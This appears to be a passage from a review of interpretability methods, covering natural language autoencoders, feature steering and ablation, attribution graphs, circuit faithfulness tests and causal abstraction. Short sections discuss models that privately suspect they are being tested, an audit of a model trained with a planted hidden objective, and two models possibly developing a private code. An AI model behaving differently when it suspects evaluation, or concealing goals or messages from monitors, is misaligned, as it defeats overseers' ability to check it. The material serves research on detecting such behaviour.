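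The second test needs examples of closely related concepts, such as fiction and sarcasm for a deception feature. The five coffee features do well on the first test but poorly on the second, since nearly all of them respond to coffee words of some kind. Standard scoring would probably not reveal this, because a vague label such as "coffee" can predict the activations of all five features reasonably well.

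A failed test doesn't always show what is wrong. When the "exposure" feature responded to photography, Ronge and colleagues could not tell whether the feature combines several concepts or o4-mini had described a single concept badly. Cronbach and Meehl faced the same ambiguity, since a surprising result may count against the questionnaire or the theory of anxiety. Researchers can try to resolve it by testing a new label on new texts. If they keep adding exceptions until the label fits every text they have tried, the confirmation is circular again.

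### Natural language autoencoders

With an SAE, training produces the features and the names come later. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary of features, and its training tests the description directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

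An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training makes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

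FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable or to relate to what h represents, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model reading a text would be thinking about. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for moving far from the style it had learned. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code.

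To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, also changing related words such as "carrots", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

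*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, presents NLAs as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. The research paper, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is much more cautious and reports that the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a particular source that the passage never mentioned. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were plausible given the text, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details.

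Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking any conclusion by another method. They also warn that the verbalizer is a full language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no such record for a claim about what the model believes or intends.

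### Can a false description rebuild the right activation?

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. An NLA's score depends only on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description.
2. To make this possible, a description has to identify the activation. It doesn't have to say what the activation does in the model.
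3. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.
4. Therefore, a high score doesn't show that the description is true.

They imagine an NLA that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may use only the first part of this description. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score. The second part might also affect the reconstruction, in which case it would raise the score if it moved the reconstruction ĥ closer to the original activation h, whether or not it was true.

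Step 2 is the easiest to question. If an activation contains the model's plan for the next line, describing the plan should help to rebuild the activation, so training should favour correct descriptions of plans to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this, since deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the deleted claims were all about the input text, not what the model was doing with it. They add that if training strongly favoured true claims, false ones should have become rarer, but their rate stayed about the same.

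*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more direct test of step 3. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The first started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the second from guesses that Claude had been told to make false. The first NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Even in the first NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training.

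Part of the explanation may be that both kinds of description usually quote the last token correctly. An NLA that started from guesses about the last token alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached 0.64. The NLA in that comparison reached about 0.8, so its descriptions added something, but an FVE in the 0.6s is possible without any account of the model's thinking.

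Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reconstructor can be used to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. He used a published NLA and ranked descriptions by how closely each one's reconstruction matched the real activation. The right description ranked above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above a version of itself with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with 35 cases.

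Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts the gap between 100 and 60 per cent, but the 60 per cent figure may be too low. Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true, but such descriptions contain many false details. Some of the changed claims were therefore probably false to begin with, and those cases would move the result towards 50 per cent however sensitive the reconstructor was to truth.

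### Evidence from outside the reconstruction score

These results support Šekrst and Geld's conclusion about the score, but they don't show that NLA descriptions are generally false. The Opus 4.6 NLA was much more accurate than the Qwen ones, although its FVE of 0.61 was lower than theirs. The best evidence for its descriptions comes from other tests, and Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never relied on the score alone.

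An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. An accurate description of the activation would explain this success well, since few people would have guessed the cause from the message alone.

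An auditing test is harder to interpret. AI investigators used an NLA to discover why a model with a planted objective behaved as it did, without access to the documents that had taught it the objective. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had learned from those documents too. When it mentioned them, the information may have come partly from its own training rather than from the activations. NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention the objective, which suggests that the activations also mattered.

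*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs reflect the structure of word analogies, which is some evidence that their descriptions follow a real structure in the activations. It also reports that NLAs work on slightly retrained versions of a model with little loss of FVE, but this finding is less informative because it again relies on the reconstruction score.

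The most important claim for safety is that NLAs can reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they checked whether the NLA's reports of it changed when they should. The reports were more common on test transcripts than on ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They also rose and fell when the researchers strengthened or weakened a direction in the activations associated with being told about a test.

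The agreement between the three checks makes a reasonable case for convergent validity. Šekrst and Geld object that the same results would appear if the activation represented only that a prompt was artificial, or had the format of a benchmark. The third check partly addresses this objection, because the direction came from comparing prompts that did and didn't tell the model it was being tested. But none of the checks distinguishes suspicion of a test from closely related concepts. Researchers could do that with an old exam question pasted in by a real user, which looks like a test but isn't one, and a realistic conversation that the model has good reason to think is staged. If suspicion appeared in the NLA's output only for the exam question, "suspects a test" would be the wrong description.

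## What does changing a feature and watching the model establish?

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active even if the model never uses the feature. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the feature's activation during a run and compare the output with an ordinary run's. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to 0. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value or adds a chosen amount to it. For example, if a "French" feature has the value 3 at some word, ablation lowers it to 0 and steering might raise it to 30. The later layers then run as usual on the altered activation.

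Changing a feature and watching the model can show whether the feature causes a behavior or only accompanies it. A French feature might be active whenever the model writes French only because both depend on the language of the prompt. If researchers ablate the feature, change nothing else, and the model switches to English, they can rule out that explanation. However, it is difficult to ablate a feature without changing anything else.

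### Keeping the reconstruction error

The obvious way to edit a feature is to change the SAE's code from z to z′ and put the new reconstruction, b + Dz′, into the network in place of the activation h. But the dictionary never reproduces h perfectly, so this also removes everything the SAE missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version that keeps the error, e = h − (b + Dz):

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

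In the second form, the edited activation is just the original plus the change in the features.

Suppose h = (4, 3) and the offset b is zero. One feature has the direction (1, 0), the French feature has the direction (0, 1), and both have the value 3. The reconstruction is (3, 3), so the error is (1, 0). A later neuron computes ReLU(first number − 3.5), so the French feature has no effect on it.

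| Edit | Activation | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 0.5 |
| French ablated, error kept | (4, 0) | 0.5 |
| French ablated, error dropped | (3, 0) | 0 |
| No feature changed, error dropped | (3, 3) | 0 |

Someone who dropped the SAE's reconstruction error would wrongly conclude that the neuron depends on French. A null edit, which passes the activation through the SAE without changing any feature, reveals the mistake because it also switches the neuron off.

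Ablating a feature while keeping the error can leave part of the concept in place. If the network represents French at strength 5 and the SAE gives it only 4, the missing 1 is in the error and remains after the ablation. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that the edited activation may be one the model would never produce by itself.

### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

The experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas comes from a March 2025 companion paper, in which Lindsey and colleagues used the methods of Ameisen and colleagues to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the researchers changed anything, the model answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The graph therefore predicted a middle step, Texas, that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

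The model might instead have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The Texas features could then be active without affecting the answer, and replacing them with California features should leave it unchanged. But the replacement changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The original model itself gave this answer, and the transcoder hadn't been trained on how the model responds to edits. General damage to the activation could have produced many wrong answers, but it would hardly ever have produced the capital of the state the researchers inserted.

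But the features still came from the transcoder. The later layers receive only the total change to the activation, so the experiment can't distinguish between two dictionaries that describe the same change with different features.

Some effects in such an experiment are also nearly guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if the attention patterns stay frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights they used to draw the arrow between the two. If a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, and the real test is whether C and the word also change. In the Dallas case, the new answer is much stronger evidence than the weak evidence of a drop in a feature that takes direct input from the Texas feature would have been.

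The answer "Sacramento" leaves two other possibilities. The California features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Asking for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas would test this, because the same edit should produce "Los Angeles" if the features represent California. The model might also have a direct link from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the Texas step, and a strong edit could have overridden it.

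### How well attribution graphs predict the effects of edits

Because a single success might be lucky or well chosen, Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predicted the effects of many edits. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, recorded the effects on downstream features, and compared these effects with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72.

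A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features influence which others. But Ameisen and colleagues used the absolute size of each effect, because their measure of influence has no sign. A feature that raised another would have counted as a success even if the graph implied a decrease.

Their test of mechanistic faithfulness is harder to pass. It makes the same edit in the local replacement model and the original model, then compares the effects. One layer after the edit, the resulting changes in activation in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the real change were (1, 0), a prediction of (0.8, 0.6) would give these figures. That prediction gets the main effect roughly right but also includes a large effect that doesn't occur.

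Over more layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes scaling factors that, in the original model, adjust when an activation grows. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

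In an experiment on the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when researchers suppressed certain features, but not what it would change to. In the graph, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the 9 instead, it answered 91. Only the last digit changed each time, as predicted. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

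The researchers also had a lot of freedom in these case studies. They usually edited several features together, tried different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often did too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In one prompt, a feature for saying a word with a certain second letter had only a minor effect at −1 times its normal value, and they had to use −5 times to get a clear effect. The more settings researchers can try, the more likely they are to find one that gives the expected result. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse.

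### Planning the next word but one

Deciding beforehand what would count as success removes some of this freedom. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether language models plan words they haven't yet written, and set two conditions for a planning feature. The feature must cause the model to write the planned word later, and to choose earlier words that fit it.

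In one of their tasks, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to write "accountant", it should first write "an" rather than "a". A feature for "accountant" therefore meets the second condition only if it influences the choice of "an".

Hanna and Ameisen included that condition because earlier studies often accepted much weaker evidence, such as the ability to predict a future word from the current activations. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, but its later numbers would be easy to predict. The first condition isn't enough either. When a model completes "The capital of Texas", it may already have a feature for Austin that will produce "Austin" two words later. The next word is "is" whatever the capital, so that feature probably plays no part in choosing it.

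They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest reliably wrote "an". The researchers looked for features that were active just before the article and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated them most. They chose these features without considering their effect on the article, so the second condition could easily have failed.

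When the model had correctly written "an", ablating these features made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by 5 made "an" much more likely. Neither edit made much difference where "a" was correct, which makes sense if "a" is the model's default and needs no plan. Ablating random features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying random features didn't help.

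Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the one that promotes "an", with no intermediate step. They froze all other features and repeated the edits. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through later features, such as those for saying "an".

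The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar planning when a model chose between "is" and "are" before the number in a sentence such as "there is 1 dog left", and that a model is much less likely to treat such a phrase as a single word. This reply is somewhat convincing, but in both tasks the model plans only one word beyond the next.

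Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning also allowed for negative results. The larger models could complete a couplet with a rhyme more than half the time, and often had features for a suitable rhyme in advance, but those features didn't shape the words leading up to it. The researchers could therefore accept the first kind of planning here and reject the second, which makes their positive results more convincing. When they steered models towards a planned word in prose, they found some planning of both kinds, and more of it in larger models.

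### Does steering show that a feature is real?

Successful steering shows that something in the later layers responds to a feature's direction, and that the direction can change the output when a researcher sets its value. Hacking's reasoning about electrons might suggest that this makes the feature real, but steering does not establish that the model uses the direction when nobody interferes.

Very strong steering can produce effects that a feature doesn't have in normal use. Suppose a feature never rises above 10 on ordinary text, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 50), where x is the feature's value. The neuron stays at zero on ordinary text, but if a researcher sets the feature to 100, the neuron's activation rises to 50 and may change the output. When Ameisen and colleagues inserted a feature that hadn't been active on a prompt, they often gave it a value well above its typical one.

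They suspect they have to exaggerate because each edit captures only part of a mechanism. If five features do the same job, for instance, an edit that suppresses only one has to push it unusually far to make up for the other four. They may well be right, and researchers can check by raising the strength gradually. If the effect begins within the normal range and grows from there, the extreme value is probably magnifying something real. An effect that appears only at extreme values could come from a neuron like the one described above. Researchers can also insert values that occur naturally, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, such as those the California features have in a text about California.

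Edits along different directions can also have the same effect. If the later layers read only the first number of an activation, adding 3 along the direction (1, 0) has the same effect on them as adding 5 along (0.6, 0.8). Success with the second direction therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists this as one of three common faults of causal interpretations. The other two are that editing a feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same edit may work on one input and fail on a similar one.

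Measuring side effects can help choose between directions. The edit along (0.6, 0.8) also adds 4 to the second number. If another part of the network uses that number, the edit will disturb something that an edit along (1, 0) would not. Otherwise, no experiment on the output can distinguish the two directions.

### Waking a dormant pathway

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how an edit can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use, even without extreme values. This can happen in a common experiment where researchers copy the part of an activation that lies along some direction from one run into another. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the problem arises when the direction mixes two components. One varies with the concept but has no connection to the output. The other can change the output but normally stays inactive.

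For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for all ordinary text, although the model would write French if it ever reached 1. The model chooses its language by some other route. A researcher now takes the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. The part of the French activation, (1, 0), that lies along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). For the English activation, (−1, 0), it is (−0.5, −0.5). Copying the French part into the English run gives

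(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model writes French. The edit has carried information from the first number into the second, which never holds that information when the model runs unedited. Copying only the first number would change nothing that later layers read, and copying only the second would replace 0 with 0. The result wrongly makes it look as if the researcher has found the direction that controls the model's language.

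In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the technical definition of these illusions is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The example above is still possible despite the reply. The disagreement is about which explanations should be called illusions, and whether the method or its use was at fault in the reported cases. Researchers can look for the problem by splitting a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and checking whether the first part varies with the concept on ordinary text. In the example, it never does. If the reply is right, this check will sometimes flag a sound explanation, so a failed check calls for further tests but doesn't refute the explanation.

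The risk is probably greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because a direction with a dormant component is more likely to be chosen. Ordinary SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so there is no particular reason to expect such mixtures from it. But the risk returns if researchers keep only the features from a large dictionary that steer best.

### When simple baselines steer better

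If SAE features were the units a model uses, we might expect them to be unusually good for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each of 500 concepts at each of four layers, each method had to work the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a single 0 gave 0.

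Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which retrains the model on examples. SAE features did worse even than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it and uses the result as the steering direction.

The contest tested the labels as well as the features. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the public labels of SAE features, so a mislabelled feature could score 0 even if it steered reliably towards something else. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore labelled the features differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They then filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect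 the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each.

With features chosen this way, SAEs came close to the result Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but still did worse than prompting. The same approach failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues tested large numbers of features with their existing labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Both could be right if a dictionary contains some features that steer well and many that steer poorly or have poor labels. The tags were also simpler concepts than the original labels, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that their features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for concept use, which simpler concepts alone wouldn't explain.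 Their comparison with LoRA is weaker because the LoRA result came from the original concepts.

Steering scores are poor evidence about what a model uses. Prompting scored highest, even though a prompt is not part of the network. Difference-in-means may beat an SAE feature because researchers build its vector for that one concept from labelled examples. The model could still depend on a feature that scores lower than these methods.

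A more directly relevant result from Jørgensen and Hansen is that steering got only slightly worse when they chose features only by when they were active, without filtering for effects on the output. Steering with a feature that was active on posts about a topic usually made the model write about that topic. Because the features weren't chosen for their effects, the topics might not have matched. The result suggests that many of these directions represent the same concept when the model reads and when it writes.

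Jørgensen and Hansen go further and suggest that successful steering confirms a feature's true label. But they tried strengths from 100 to 575 and picked the one with the best ratings, whether or not the feature ever reaches that value on ordinary text. They also describe steering as controlled damage, and their examples fit that description. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a "China" feature turned up, it answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Both answers got full marks for using the concept, even though the second didn't answer the user's question.

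### What a convincing intervention needs

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers should keep the feature within its normal range when they edit it, and correctly predict the edit's effect. For claims about mechanisms, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a change in behaviour without adequate controls as weak evidence, and a predicted effect from a targeted edit as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, researchers must also rule out reconstruction error and other pathways as explanations for the effect.

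The effect should be specific as well. If ablating a French feature stops the model from writing French but also ruins its arithmetic, the edit may just have damaged the model. Researchers should measure abilities they expect to stay the same, and also try a change of the same size in a random direction. The ablations in the planning study come close to this standard. They set features to zero, which is an ordinary value for a feature. The predicted effect was on one particular word, and random features served as a control.

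New inputs matter because an edit can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that makes a model use masculine forms when it translates sentences about doctors into Spanish. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and ablating it would have the same effect either way. Only the first would be a sign of bias. Researchers can tell which it responds to only by testing different sentences, such as some about men who aren't doctors.

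An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret too. Suppose two features each add 1 to the input of a later neuron, which becomes active whenever its input is at least 1. The model uses both, but removing either one leaves the neuron active because the other is enough. The two groups of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B may have compensated for each other in this way. Before concluding that the model doesn't use a feature, researchers need to find the others that could have the same effect and remove them at the same time.

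## How can a whole circuit or algorithm be confirmed?

Editing one feature tests one link in an explanation. Researchers who report a circuit make the broader claim that they can explain how the model does a task without considering the rest of the network. Naming the algorithm that the circuit follows is a stronger claim still.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

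### Three conditions for a circuit

Researchers draw a network as a diagram whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and MLP sublayers, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a selection of these edges. It usually has to meet three conditions:

1. *It reproduces the behaviour.* With everything else switched off, the circuit does the task as the whole network does. Researchers often call this faithfulness.
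2. *Nothing needed is missing.* With the circuit switched off and everything else left on, the network can no longer do the task.
3. *Nothing in it is idle.* Removing any edge makes a difference.

The third condition is necessary because the whole network trivially meets the first two. The second rules out a circuit that is only one of two copies of a mechanism, since the other copy takes over when the circuit is switched off.

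### How to switch off the rest of a network

Later parts of a network use the outputs of earlier parts, so researchers who switch a part off have to replace its output with another value. They may use zero, the part's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists five further choices, including whether to replace a part's whole output or only what it sends along one connection, and whether to do so at every token. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

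Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's performance. They measured performance by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one:

recovered = (circuit's score for right name − its score for wrong name) / (same difference in the full model) × 100

Miller and colleagues varied the method and got scores above 100 per cent with some versions and below 0 with others. The original claim was about particular edges at particular tokens, and the version that best matched it gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

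The result even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the differences in scores on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 3 and 0.3 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 188 per cent. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the model on average, but its results varied so much between prompts that it did not match the model on many individual sentences.

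Some of the disagreement between methods is harmless, because they test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. The program uses each token's position, which one edge carries. The edge's activation at a given position is the same in every text, so replacing it with the activation from another text changes nothing, and the edge seems unimportant. Replacing it with zero removes the position information, and the edge seems essential. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network and another like it, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once the correct circuits were defined using the same replacement values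 as the methods.

### Testing six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the three conditions into statistical tests. For the first, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. For the second, once the circuit is switched off, the remaining network's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's. For the third, they added random paths, which they assumed were useless, to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. An edge of the real circuit counted as unnecessary if removing it had no larger effect.

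The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained networks. Among these four, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences, predicting "ley" after "Durs" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in code documentation. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

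| Circuit | Reproduces the behaviour | Nothing missing | Nothing idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which failed every test, are the only ones here from GPT-2. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. But failing these strict tests doesn't make a circuit worthless. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than most random circuits did, even when the random ones contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. They also contained many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50 per cent from the greater-than circuit with little effect.

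Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass. The first test also measures how often the circuit outperforms the model but not by how much, so a circuit that did much better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the rest would pass.

### A common benchmark

If every study switches off the network in its own way, nobody can compare methods for finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore fixed the procedure for four tasks and several language models. Parts outside the circuit always receive their activations from a specified alternative prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is

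f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m measures the model's preference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to the alternative prompt, and "nothing" is the network with every part replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the full model. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and its score is the average distance between f and 1 over the whole range. Zero is perfect.

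Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, where lower is better. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each edge carried its value from the alternative prompt. It scored 0.04 or less on indirect objects in all four language models, and 0.22 on difficult school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits it finds are therefore much better than chance, including on the science questions, which were not designed for interpretability research.

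The benchmark also includes a network with a planted circuit, so Mueller and colleagues could check whether the methods find the right edges as well as the right outputs. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. The highest score was 0.81, and the method that did best overall on outputs scored 0.71. Testing every edge exactly, without the gradient shortcut, gave the best outputs of any method for indirect objects in GPT-2, but scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit, worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the failure, and the two results come from different networks. But no method came close to finding all the planted edges, so good outputs on the other tasks are limited evidence that the edges are right.

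### How much a circuit changes when the prompts change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit, much as retraining with a new seed tests whether SAE features reappear. They applied gradient methods from the same family as the benchmark's best method to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three tasks. For each, they drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again on each new set.

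The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. When the prompts were resampled with repeats, the average overlap was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72 per cent of their edges. The average rose to about 0.8 when newly generated prompts or paraphrases were used instead. Resampling with repeats is probably a harsher test because each resampled set contains only about 63 per cent of the original prompts.

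Changing the settings of the search had much larger effects. In one version of Llama, two searches for the greater-than circuit returned 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts. The searches differed in how they combined results across prompts and in which replacement values they used. If, as Miller and colleagues argue, new replacement values change the question, some difference between the circuits is to be expected. That argument doesn't apply when only the sample of prompts changes.

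Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations of the model, which makes their instability less worrying. In the resampling test with repeats, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 44 per cent of inputs on average. Some of the variation may also be real. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of every edge exactly for indirect objects in GPT-2, each edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, typically by about half its average size. The network may rely on an edge more for some sentences than for others. A small core of important edges could also be stable while minor ones vary, but their measure would not show this because it counts all edges equally. Méloux and colleagues recommend that published circuits be accompanied by a report of how much they change under resampling.

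### Causal abstraction

Knowing which edges matter does not show what they compute. Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. To test this, researchers match each internal variable of the algorithm with some part of the network. In an interchange intervention, they then copy that part's activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

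Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm is (a + b) + c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), where a + b is 9. If we have found the part of the network that holds a + b, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should produce 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 rules out some alternatives. If later layers ignored this part of the network, the answer would stay at 6, and if it held the whole sum, the answer would be 15. But if the network actually computed a + (b + c) and this part held b + c, the answer would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the two algorithms predict different answers:

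| What the part holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| a and b, not yet added | 12 | 12 |

The choice of inputs therefore matters, and Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling them can miss the crucial cases. More inputs would not help with the last row, because a part that holds a and b separately gives the same answers as one that holds their sum, whichever source input is used. Interchange interventions can show that all the information about a + b that later layers use passes through a certain place, but not that the network has done the addition by that point.

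Researchers summarise many swaps by the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer / all swaps tested

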